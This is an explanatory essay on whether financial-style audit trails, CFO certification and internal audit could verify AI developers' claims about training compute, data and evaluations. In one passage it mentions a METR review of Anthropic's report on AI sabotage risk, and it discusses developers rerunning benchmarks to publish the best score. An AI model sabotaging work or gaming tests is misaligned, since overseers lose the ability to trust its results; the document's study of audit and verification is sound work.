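# Financial-style audit trails for AI developers: can CFO-owned records of training data, compute and evaluations support verification?

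## What a financial audit checks and what AI developers claim

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish figures on how much computing power and text they used to build their models, and on how the models scored in tests. Outsiders can seldom check these figures. Financial reporting has an established way of handling the same problem. A company keeps dated records of its transactions, its chief financial officer (CFO) answers for the figures in its accounts, and an independent auditor tests those figures, partly against records the company does not control, such as a bank's.

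A financial-style audit trail for AI would extend this arrangement to training data, computing power and test results. An audit trail is a dated record that lets a checker trace a reported figure back to the events behind it, and trace those events forward to the figure. How much of the arrangement would work for AI depends on what AI developers claim and on what an audit checks, which is less than many people suppose.

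### One purchase in the books

Companies keep their accounts by double entry, recording each transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. A debit increases assets (what the company owns) and expenses; a credit increases liabilities (what it owes) and revenue. Each also reduces the accounts that the other increases, so a credit to the cash account means money has gone out. Suppose a small AI developer rents 1,000 hours of chip time from a cloud provider in December, at $2 an hour, and pays in January.

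| Date | Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December | Developer uses the chips and receives the invoice | Computing expense, $2,000 | Accounts payable, $2,000 |
| 15 January | Developer pays | Accounts payable, $2,000 | Cash, $2,000 |

The ledger is the full set of these accounts. Each account has an opening balance, a dated list of debits and credits, and a closing balance, and the company's accountants use the totals to prepare its financial statements. The cloud provider records the same sale in its own ledger as $2,000 of revenue and $2,000 that a customer owes, so each company has a record of the sale that the other cannot edit.

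Debits must equal credits, so an error on one side shows up in the totals. If the bookkeeper enters $2,000 as the debit and $200 as the credit, the totals differ by $1,800. But the books still balance if the bookkeeper never enters the December invoice, or enters an invented invoice on both sides. To find errors like these, someone has to look outside the ledger.

### Assertions, samples and evidence

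An auditor tests a figure such as "computing expense, $1.2 million" as several specific claims, each of which can fail on its own. *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, calls these claims assertions. Management makes them, some only by implication. The international list of assertions is slightly more detailed, and *The audit of assertions*, a student guide from the accountancy body ACCA, gives a sample test for each entry. Five assertions matter most for AI records.

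| Assertion | What it means for the computing bill | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Existence (for events, "occurrence") | The developer really rented the hours in the ledger | Pick ledger entries and find the invoice behind each |
| Completeness | No rental is missing | Pick invoices or usage records and find each in the ledger |
| Accuracy | The amounts are right | Multiply hours by price again |
| Cut-off | December's hours are in December's accounts | Check the dates of the last usage records before year end |
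| Classification | Each cost is in the right account | Read the invoices to see whether the hours went on training or on serving customers |

Auditors test existence and completeness with the same documents, but in opposite directions. In ACCA's example of a machine register, an auditor tests existence by picking machines from the register and looking for them. To test whether the register is complete, the auditor has to pick machines on the factory floor and check whether they are in the register.

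Auditors can examine every item, but they usually hand-pick some or draw a sample. Under PCAOB rules, they cannot project results from hand-picked items onto the rest. Suppose 2 percent of the developer's 3,000 recorded invoices are false. A random sample of 60 has about a 70 percent chance of including at least one false invoice, and a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance. But no sample from the ledger, however large, will include an invoice that nobody entered. Auditors can examine every item when software can do the work, which should be easier with computer logs than with paper.

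The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company above evidence from inside it, and does not accept answers from staff as sufficient by themselves. An auditor who relies on information the company produced must test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's internal controls over it, meaning the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud in its records.

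### Materiality and reasonable assurance

An error in a company's accounts is material if it would probably change the judgement of a reasonable person relying on them. Many accountants use a rule of thumb that anything under 5 percent is immaterial. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, accepted this rule in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), but only as a first step. Their opening example is a company that overstates its net income by 4 percent. An error that small might be harmless, but it can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, conceals an unlawful transaction, or makes the company appear to comply with a regulation.

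The auditor still needs a number to plan the work. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11*, now superseded by AS 2105, required the auditor to express materiality as a specified amount and to set a lower "tolerable misstatement" for individual accounts, so that small errors do not add up to a large one. With earnings of $10 million, that might mean $500,000 overall, or 5 percent of earnings, and $300,000 for any one account. In practice, the threshold is flexible. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, read companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors and found that in most cases managers called the error immaterial although it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often by a wide margin. Errors that reach such correspondence may well be more contested than most, but the threshold matters for exactly those errors.

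A count of chip-hours has no obvious equivalent to earnings on which to base the percentage. The regulatory example may be a more useful guide. If a law applies to models above a fixed amount of training compute, leaving out 2 percent matters little for a model far from that threshold, but it can make a model just over the threshold appear to fall below it.

The auditor gives an opinion, with reasonable assurance, on whether the financial statements as a whole present the company's position fairly, in all material respects. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* defines reasonable assurance as a high level of assurance that is not absolute. ("Limited" assurance rests on less work and is weaker.) Management remains responsible for preparing the statements, and the auditor must be independent of the company both in fact and in appearance. In some audits the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the company's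 internal controls over financial reporting are effective. The auditor does not judge whether the company is well run or worth investing in. Similarly, an AI audit on the same pattern could support the statement that a developer ran certain tests and got certain results, but it would not establish that the model is safe.

### The proposal to borrow the model

The idea of applying financial auditing to AI entered US policy in March 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published a report on AI accountability. Its chapter *Financial Assurance* (2024) calls the financial system "an obvious referent for AI assurance" and describes how responsibilities are divided within it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting standards, and the SEC recognises them. The PCAOB, overseen by the SEC,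 sets standards for auditors, registers and inspects audit firms, and can punish them.

Much of the enthusiasm came from comments the agency had received. The accounting firm PwC recommended financial reporting to policymakers as "the gold standard" for reliable information about companies. PwC sells audits, so it would gain from the comparison, but it acknowledged that the crash of 1929 led to the first audit requirements, and that the collapse of Enron and other companies in the early 2000s led to management's duty to report on internal controls. NTIA drew several ideas from the comments, including an oversight board for AI auditors, annual assessments by public companies of their own controls over AI risk, with an auditor attesting to them, and disclosure of each audit's terms and methods. The agency judged the financial audit system "relatively effective", acknowledged that it has critics,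 and called it worth exploring further. Its chapter covers institutions and leaves open whether AI developers hold the kind of records that such institutions could audit, which depends on how developers build a model.

### The terms of AI training

A training run is one continuous process of adjusting the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. The first and largest run, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Many of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and one GPU working for one hour is a GPU-hour. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, alternating between further training and tests. A released model therefore comes from several runs. Its developer will usually have done other runs,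 either experiments or failures, that did not lead to the released model.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the larger of two new models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Only 49 billion are active at a time, because the design sends each piece of text through a small part of the network.

Those pieces of text are called tokens. Each is often a word or part of a word, and developers state the size of their training data in tokens. The same book can come to a different number of tokens at each company, because each developer splits text using its own vocabulary. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 129,280 vocabulary entries for DeepSeek V3 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

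A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one elementary piece of arithmetic, and training compute is usually a count of them. The near-identical FLOPS is a speed, operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the two to a stock and a flow: a machine that runs at one petaFLOPS (a quadrillion operations a second) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP. There are two ways to arrive at a total for a training run. One starts from the model. *UberWeb* (2026) uses the standard approximation

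total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who puts in all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake gets an answer 33 times too high.

The other way starts from the chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours of pre-training at an average of 65.52 trillion operations a second, which is 21 percent of the chip's peak speed (the utilisation). Multiplying the hours by 3,600 seconds and by the average speed gives 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the paper's figure. Recalculation is a standard audit procedure, but it tests only accuracy and would not detect 50,000 hours missing from the reported total.

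An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Often it is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. The score depends on more than the model. For example, DeepSeek-AI reports that its smaller model does about as well as the larger one on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. Scores also rise if the test questions were in the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release tend to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

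### Four kinds of claim

Developers make roughly four kinds of public claims, about compute used, data used, test results and safety practices. The thing a reader most needs checked varies with the kind of claim, though less than one might expect.

For compute, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages from October 2026 and lists GPU-hours for seven stages of training and preparation, which add up to about 53,200. The developers say openly that the list covers only the "released lineage" and leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. Another project, from a month earlier, shows how much such omissions might matter. *It's All Training* (2026) counts every job on the cluster related to its synthetic training corpus, including development but excluding two groups of comparison runs. The total is 16,044 GPU-hours, of which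 only 6,144.6, or 38 percent, went on producing the final corpus. Even this fuller count excludes 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced training examples for the project's auxiliary models. Both sets of figures can be accurate, but their completeness needs checking, and that requires someone to decide first what the total should include.

Published costs can also be mistaken for ledger figures. *EngGPT2* reports a cost of €500,000, which assumes €2 for each of 250,000 GPU-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, which is exactly $2 for each of its 2.788 million GPU-hours. Both figures are GPU-hours multiplied by a round price, whereas a CFO's ledger would record the amount the company paid.

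DeepSeek-AI also provides an example of a data claim, describing its training material as more than 32 trillion "diverse and high-quality tokens". Most readers probably care less about whether the true number is 32 or 34 trillion than about whether the material includes copyrighted books, private information or questions from the benchmarks on which the model later does well. A developer has little reason to invent such sources and some reason to leave them out, so completeness is again the assertion at risk, this time for data sources rather than computing jobs.

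The same company reports that in its internal evaluation the larger model, at maximum reasoning effort, outperforms Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approaches Claude Opus 4.5. An outsider may want to confirm that the tests took place, but it is harder to establish how many there were. Suppose a score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer who runs the test ten times and publishes the best result gains about 3 points on average without improving the model, and every entry in the record of the published run is still true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

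Claims about safety practices are different because an auditor must first check that the safeguard exists and is working. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards during 2025 because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Checking such safeguards is more like giving an opinion on a company's internal controls than on its accounts. The conclusion also goes out of date faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

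Three of the four kinds of claim therefore depend mainly on completeness, which an auditor cannot test by starting from the company's own list. The auditor has to start from evidence outside the list, such as the goods on a factory floor in an inventory audit, and check that the list includes it.

### The argument in four premises

The case for giving AI developers an audit trail on the financial pattern can be set out as four premises:

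1. Developers can restate their claims as claims about records.
2. They can keep those records intact.
3. An outsider can check the records against something the developer does not control.
4. Whoever signs for the records bears a cost if they are false.

The first premise holds for some claims. "We used 53,200 GPU-hours" is a statement about records. "Diverse and high-quality" becomes one only when someone sets criteria for both terms, and "safe" may never become one. Company accounts also contain many estimates, and auditors have ways to test the assumptions behind them, so this problem is less serious than it looks. But an audit would still cover a narrower claim than the one in the press release.

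Double entry gives the second premise some support in finance that it lacks in AI. If someone deletes one side of a payment, the books no longer balance, but deleting a line from a log of computing jobs creates no such mismatch because no other entry depends on it. Developers would need some substitute, such as a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code computed from the file and deposited with someone else. The code can later show whether the file has changed since it was computed, but not whether anything was left out before then.

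Most of the doubt concerns the third premise. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own record of the hours. If the two records really are separate, an auditor can reconcile them by comparing them and explaining every difference. But text collected from the open web comes with no invoice, and a test that a company runs on its own model and machines may involve no second party. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information for reasons like these, but they concede that it is not yet feasible to reach the levels of assurance at which an auditor could rule out serious deception.

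The fourth premise concerns people more than records. The CFO of a US public company personally certifies its financial reports and can face penalties for a false certification, whereas a technical paper about a model usually carries no comparable signature. Adding one would change little without the third premise, because a signatory whom nobody can catch has little to fear. The third premise also depends on the fourth. If signatories face no penalty for false figures, an auditor who finds one can correct it, but the finding gives the next developer no reason to be careful.

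## The finance chief as owner of company data

A company that wants outsiders to believe its AI records must first decide who is accountable for them, so that someone can be penalized if a figure is false. In financial reporting that person is mainly the CFO, who signs for numbers that other people produce on systems the CFO does not run.

### What it means to own a figure

The Journal of Accountancy's *Data governance*, a guide for finance staff, describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose plants all report "shipments" but mean different things by the word. Some count the pounds shipped after returns, some count gross pounds, and some use revenue. Each plant's system may work perfectly, yet head office cannot add the figures up. In the example, the company solves this by naming a data owner with authority to approve a single definition. (The guide credits the change with cutting preparation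 time by about 40 percent, which in a hypothetical company is an illustration and not a finding.)

Owning a figure in this sense means being accountable for the result. Custody means running the system that holds the records, and technical responsibility means making sure the system records things correctly. At an AI developer, three different groups might hold these roles for a published total of GPU-hours.

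| Role | Who it might be | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | The team that operates the computing cluster | The job logs exist and staff can retrieve them |
| Technical expert | The engineer who maintains the logging software | The logs record hours correctly |
| Owner | The executive who approves the total | The published figure is right and means what readers will take it to mean |

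The developers of the Indian-language model in the previous section left discarded runs and retries out of their 53,200 GPU-hours. Nobody can tell from a log whether that was the right choice. The data's owner has to define what counts toward the total and defend that definition, even if they have never used the cluster.

### What gives the signature force

Under section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and the CFO each sign a certification with every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls and confirm that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls, and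 about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in them.

Section 906 adds a certification backed by criminal penalties. An officer who signs knowing that the report does not comply with the law faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the limits rise to $5 million and twenty years.

Both certifications depend on what the signer knew. Weston Smith, a former CFO of the hospital company HealthSouth, pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included false certification. The company's chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had also certified its accounts, but he argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The duty to evaluate controls narrows this defence somewhat, because an officer who certifies that the controls work has claimed to know how problems would be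 reported to senior management.

Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to attest to that assessment, although many smaller and newer companies are exempt.

Segregation of duties, one of the oldest controls, means that no single person can authorise a transaction, record it and handle the money. When the small developer in the earlier example rents 1,000 hours of chip time, one employee orders the hours, another enters the invoice and a third approves the payment, so at least two of them would have to collude to get a fake invoice paid. Training records may well lack this protection, because the engineer who launches a run could also keep its log and write the total into the technical paper.

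The audit committee guards against the CFO pressuring the auditor. It consists of independent board members, and in a listed company the committee, not the CFO, hires the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. An auditor who disagrees with the CFO can therefore go to people who outrank the CFO.

These rules apply only to companies that file reports with the SEC, and the two certifications cover only those reports. Neither certification covers a GPU-hour total in a technical paper, even if a listed company published it.

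### Whether section 404 improved reporting

Congress and the SEC exempted some companies from the auditor's attestation, so researchers can compare companies with and without it. This comparison is probably the best evidence of how much an outside check adds to management's own assessment of its controls, a question that also matters for AI records. A company is exempt if its public float (the market value of shares that outside investors hold) is below $75 million, or below $700 million with annual revenue under $100 million. "Emerging growth companies" are exempt for up to five years after listing.

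The costs are easier to estimate than the benefits, though auditors do not bill for attestation separately. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out reviews for Congress, looked at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Median audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. They had risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies pay for a trial run, and rose by another $47,000 the year after. After controlling for revenue, the GAO found that companies subject to attestation paid 19 percent more than exempt ones. The sample was random, but the GAO warns against generalising from it.

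A study summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog gives much higher estimates. It compares companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million, on either side of the $75 million cutoff, from 2004 to 2015. Those that had to comply paid 50 percent more in audit fees and had 25 percent higher overheads. The comparison assumes that companies near the cutoff are otherwise alike, which is doubtful if some keep their float low to stay exempt. It also includes the expensive early years, before the PCAOB reduced the required procedures in 2007.

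*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates what exempt companies gained and lost. According to freewritings.law (2018), the study compared the growth in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014. Exemption saved $388 million in fees from 2007 to 2014. However, exempt companies that failed to report weak controls, and so did not fix them, lost an estimated $719 million in operating performance. The failure to report also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value. Adding the last two figures would not give the cost of exemption, because a delayed fall in the share price harms people who buy in the meantime but benefits those who sell to them.

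Newer evidence is less favourable to attestation. The SEC's proposed rule *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) cites a study of companies that the SEC exempted from attestation in 2020 because their revenue was under $100 million. The study found no significant difference between these companies and those still subject to attestation in how often managers reported material weaknesses (control flaws serious enough to let a material error through) or in the quality of their financial reports. But the exempted companies had recently been through attestation, and their controls may take years to weaken. The SEC makes a similar point about the companies it now proposes to exempt.

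Data on restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, are also hard to interpret because company size and age seem to matter at least as much as attestation does. According to SEC figures reproduced by the GAO, about 2.5 percent of small exempt companies issued a material restatement each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7 percent of mid-sized companies subject to attestation. The rate was 1.5 percent for the largest companies, which are also subject to attestation, and 4.0 percent for emerging growth companies, which are exempt.

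Attestation also gives little early warning. The GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts. Auditors had given only 34 percent of them an adverse opinion on controls during the period of misreporting or in the year before it. The other 66 percent had a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised only after the problem was public. In a separate study of 127 frauds, auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36.

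In a footnote to its proposal, the SEC reports that staff found only two cases in which the auditor and management disagreed about whether controls were effective, across all the companies and years in its database with both assessments. An auditor can improve reporting even when disagreements are this rare, because managers who know that an auditor will test the same controls have good reason not to call them effective when they are not, and the two sides would normally resolve any disagreement before publication. Two studies support this explanation. A 2011 SEC staff study found that auditors' testing had generally exposed deficiencies that management had not disclosed, and Ge and colleagues found misreporting at companies where no auditor tested the controls.

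Attestation probably makes managers somewhat more honest about their controls, but it detects fraud poorly. Its cost of $219,000 is a serious objection for a small company but a weak one for a large AI developer. At $2 an hour, the same money buys about 110,000 GPU-hours, less than half of what EngGPT2's developers used for pre-training. An attestation covering training logs might cost more because it would need auditors with scarcer skills.

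US regulators are considering loosening the arrangement that AI policy would borrow. The SEC's May 2026 proposal would exempt another 1,596 companies from attestation, about 60 percent of those now subject to it, and would give every newly registered company at least five years' grace regardless of size. In a comment letter, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) objects that this turns a temporary concession for young companies into the permanent default for about 81 percent of companies. The New York Stock Exchange separately asked the SEC in July 2026 to give newly listed companies five years, instead of one, to set up an internal audit function. The exchange argues that such a function is hard to build while a company is still growing, according to the law firm Goodwin's *NYSE seeks to extend internal audit transition period to five years* (2026). Cohn (2026), in *IIA urges SEC to reject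 NYSE audit proposal*, reports that the internal auditors' professional body opposes the change.

If both proposals took effect, an AI developer could list its shares in New York and go five years without an internal audit function or an outside opinion on its controls. It could obtain the outside opinion voluntarily, but the SEC estimates that fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies did so in 2024.

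### Figures outside the ledger

The CFO's signature already covers some figures that never pass through the ledger. Companies report key performance indicators (KPIs) such as active users or sales per store, and investors may care about these more than about some lines in the accounts. In guidance from January 2020, the SEC told companies to define each metric and explain how they calculate it, why it is useful to investors and how management uses it. It also told them to disclose any important change in method, and reminded them to maintain effective disclosure controls over these metrics.

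Disclosure controls are a company's procedures for getting all the information it must disclose in its SEC reports to the right people, correctly and on time. Internal control over financial reporting is narrower and concerns the reliability of the financial statements. The chief executive and CFO evaluate both, but the auditor attests only to the controls over financial reporting. The CFO's certification therefore covers a count of monthly users in an annual report, but an audit opinion usually does not. The auditor reads the surrounding text for conflicts with the accounts, which is much less work than testing the count.

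A developer that put its training compute in its annual report would be in the same position. It would have to define the figure, which would at least mean disclosing whether failed runs were included, and two executives would risk penalties if they knew the figure was false. The figure would still have less support than the revenue figure in the same report.

Banking offers a precedent for naming people responsible for models, although "model" in banking mostly means a statistical tool, such as one that estimates credit losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, in which they asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people other than the developers validate them, and divide the work into roles of ownership, control and compliance. In April 2026 three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model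 Risk Management* (2026), which applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance keeps the central idea of SR 11-7, "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get the model changed. The agencies also consider it sound practice to name who is responsible for each stage of a model's life. Internal auditors check whether the bank's process for managing models is rigorous and whether staff follow it, but they do not repeat the validation.

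The guidance has two large gaps as a precedent for AI developers. First, a bank will face no supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it, though regulators can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. Second, the agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance does not cover a large language model even inside a bank. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on both, according to the consultancy briefing *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (CRA, 2026). Expertise, independence and standing are still useful criteria for choosing who owns a developer's records.

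### The case for the CFO and the objections

Trade writers and consultancies want to extend the CFO's role. TechTarget's *Data governance fails without CFO ownership*, an opinion piece, argues that a central data office can publish standards but cannot make other departments spend time and money following them, whereas finance can. *Four questions boards are asking CFOs about AI governance*, from EY, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice to CFOs, says that boards expect finance chiefs to understand whether controls over AI output work. Neither piece offers evidence that companies do better when the CFO is in charge, and both are about businesses that use data and AI, not those that train models. But there are reasons to think a developer's CFO might be a good owner of its data.

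A finance department did not build the model, so it has less pride at stake than a research team that has put months into a training run and would like the results to look good. It can also ask naive questions about missing jobs. However, the CFO still has a commercial bias, because CFOs commonly hold shares or options and lead the effort to raise money from investors who will read the benchmark scores. At HealthSouth, finance chiefs took part in the company's accounting fraud. Financial reporting has never relied on the CFO being disinterested, which is why it adds an auditor and an audit committee. The conflict of interest is therefore a reason to put a check on the CFO, but not necessarily to choose someone else.

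Finance departments are also used to closing the books on a fixed date, keeping the supporting documents and refusing to sign until someone has explained any discrepancies. Few research groups work like this. However, a CFO cannot judge the contents of a training log. If a log showed a run restarting from an earlier saved version of the model, only an engineer could say whether the hours before the restart produced anything the final model used. CFOs already rely on specialists for figures they cannot judge themselves. An insurer's CFO relies on actuaries to estimate future claims, and an oil company's relies on engineers to estimate reserves. Division heads commonly certify their own figures to the CFO before the CFO certifies the whole. The same practice could work for AI records, provided the specialists have agreed rules to follow. Actuaries and petroleum engineers have professional standards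 that a second specialist can apply to the same data, but the standards for benchmark scores are much less developed.

Personal liability is the strongest argument for the CFO, since someone who might go to prison will probably ask more questions. But the CFO cannot normally order a researcher to register an experiment or stop the research team from rerunning a test, and people who are liable for things they cannot control tend to issue disclaimers or resign. Control over spending partly makes up for this lack of authority. A CFO could refuse to pay for chip time without a registered project code, and large training runs cost too much to escape such a rule. Evaluations cost less, and rerunning a benchmark until the score looks good might use too little computing time to show up in a budget check.

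The CFO is a plausible owner of compute records, which are closely tied to spending, but a much less plausible owner of evaluation records. Training data probably falls between the two, since only the licensed part comes with contracts and payments.

### Safety officers, internal auditors and boards

A chief safety officer would understand the evaluations far better than a CFO, but the officer's staff may have designed and run them, so the officer would be vouching for the department's own work. A CFO can usually hold up the accounts by refusing to sign. Sarbanes-Oxley requires no certification from a safety officer, whose signature would matter about as much only if the company could not release a model without it.

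A board committee has enough authority to own the figures, because it can overrule and replace executives. But directors meet only periodically and mostly see what management shows them. If a committee owned the figures, there would also be nobody above it to hear complaints about them, and an audit committee is useful because it hears such complaints.

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who examine a company's controls and report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail what internal auditors could do at an AI developer. The paper responds partly to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must make someone responsible for checking that they manage systemic risks adequately, and must have the results reported to the board or its equivalent,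 but the code does not specify who does the checking. The paper distinguishes three levels of audit.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they cannot establish from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, validity of evaluations, reliability of filters | Whether thieves could steal the model's parameters |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | How often attempts to defeat the model's safeguards succeed |
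| Governance | Who may approve a release, board oversight, accuracy of public disclosures | Whether the technical controls work |

Model-level findings go out of date fastest and cost the most to produce. Governance audits are cheap and last longer, but they can miss technical problems. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies when attackers exploited a known, unpatched flaw in 2017. The system level matters most for the records that concern a CFO, because it includes whether the logs capture what they should. Auditors can also reuse the most from existing audits of computer systems at this level.

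Deciding who should do the work is harder. Employees can see sensitive material without its leaving the company, but outsiders may feel that the company is "marking [its] own homework", and staff who move from a safety team may end up auditing controls they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to secrets and may also be selling the company other services. The paper favours a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists. As an example of the flexibility this allows, it cites a review by the evaluation group METR of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence itself. This limits leaks, but such responses would not be enough on their own in a financial audit.

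Timing is also difficult. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but the paper cites an interval of about 110 days between major model releases, so an annual audit would happen about once every three releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance, more frequent ones for the riskiest areas, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks that give only limited assurance. Even a rapid review would take up to half the time between releases. They base their case on professional standards and experience in other industries, and nobody has yet shown how well such a function works at an AI developer.

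Internal auditors could not own the records, because they would then be testing figures they were accountable for. Bank regulators keep model validation separate from internal audit for much the same reason. A more workable division would give the CFO the compute totals and the register of every training run and evaluation, including those that failed. The head of research or safety would certify the technical content, such as whether a test measures what the company says it measures. Internal auditors would check the register against the machines' logs and report to a board committee that could hold back a figure when the executives disagree.

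## Audit trails for training runs

An internal auditor who compares a register of training runs with the machines' logs can check only what those logs record. Developers already save much of what an auditor would want, because engineers need it to resume a run after a failure. To turn these records into an audit trail, developers would have to protect the entries from later editing and link them so that an auditor could trace a published total back to the events behind it.

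### What a complete trail would hold

The table compares the records for one training run with Annex XI of the AI Act, which lists the technical documentation the EU requires from providers of general-purpose models.

| Record | What it contains | Nearest item in Annex XI |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Who authorised the run, its budget and any later changes | None |
| Code | The exact version of the training program and its software libraries | A description of the training process |
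| Data list | Every file, in the order the model processed it | Type, origin and curation of the data, number of data points |
| Configuration | Model size, learning rate, random seeds and other settings | Architecture, number of parameters, main design choices and the reasons for them |
| Chips and hours | Which chips ran, and from when to when | Total compute, training time, energy use |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the model saved during training | None |
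| Restarts | Each failure, and the checkpoint from which the run resumed | None |

For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires documentation of evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing and system architecture. All of this documentation describes the finished model, whereas an audit trail records the events that produced it. A provider could therefore complete the documentation accurately without mentioning any failed jobs.

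The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for this documentation that specifies how precise each number must be. The EU's AI Office can request training compute to at least two significant figures and chip time to at least one. The form's example of chip time, 4 × 10⁵ days on Nvidia A100 chips, could mean anything from 350,000 to 450,000 days, so a regulator comparing the two numbers would notice only large errors. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also check its integrity and protect it from "unintended alterations", but the code prescribes no method and does not require them to deposit anything with an outsider.

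Energy use is not always an independent check on the compute reported for a training run. A provider that does not know its energy use may base the figure on the computing resources it used, and the two figures will then agree even if the compute figure is wrong. The Commission has been consulting on how to measure energy use, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

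*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a copy of the model's weights (its parameters) is not enough to continue a training run exactly. A full checkpoint also holds the running averages that the training algorithm keeps of past updates, the position in the data, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generator. If any of these is missing, the resumed run can differ from the original even though the weights look plausible.

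### Following one figure back to its source

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model for 172,032 GPU-hours on 512 rented GPUs. Its trail might contain these entries.

| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 16:00 | Head of research approves run 17, up to 180,000 GPU-hours |
| 2 | 3 March, 10:00 | Run starts on 512 GPUs with code version 4.2, data list 9 and configuration 31 |
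| 3 | 7 March, 10:00 | Software saves a checkpoint at step 20,000 |
| 4 | 8 March, 10:00 | Network fault stops the run at step 25,000 |
| 5 | 8 March, 14:00 | Run resumes from the checkpoint at step 20,000 |
| 6 | 17 March, 14:00 | Run ends at step 65,000 and software saves the final model |

The run was active for 120 hours between entries 2 and 4 and for 216 hours between entries 5 and 6. Multiplying the sum, 336 hours, by 512 gives the reported total. A checker would then look up the start and stop times in the cluster's job log and confirm that the run stayed within the approved budget.

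The entries also support two other totals. The total is 159,744 GPU-hours without the 24 hours before the fault, since nothing from that period survives in the final model. It is 174,080 with those 24 hours and the four hours the chips stood idle during the repair, which a cloud provider would probably bill for too. Each figure is defensible, so whoever is responsible for the published number has to say which one it is. To test completeness, the checker starts from the cluster's log instead.

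Real runs have the same gaps. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Gensyn on a small language model, gives a total of 29.5 days on six machines with eight GPUs each. Training took 27.8 of those days, and failures and engineering problems took the rest. The run therefore took about 34,000 GPU-hours including the lost time, or about 32,000 without it.

### How hashes make later changes visible

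Anyone with permission to edit the log above could change the start date in entry 2 from 3 March to 6 March and remove 36,864 GPU-hours from the total. Developers can make such edits detectable with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same code, a file that differs by one comma gives an unrelated code, and nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same code. A developer can therefore deposit the code for a data list without revealing the list, and later show that the list it hands over is the same one.

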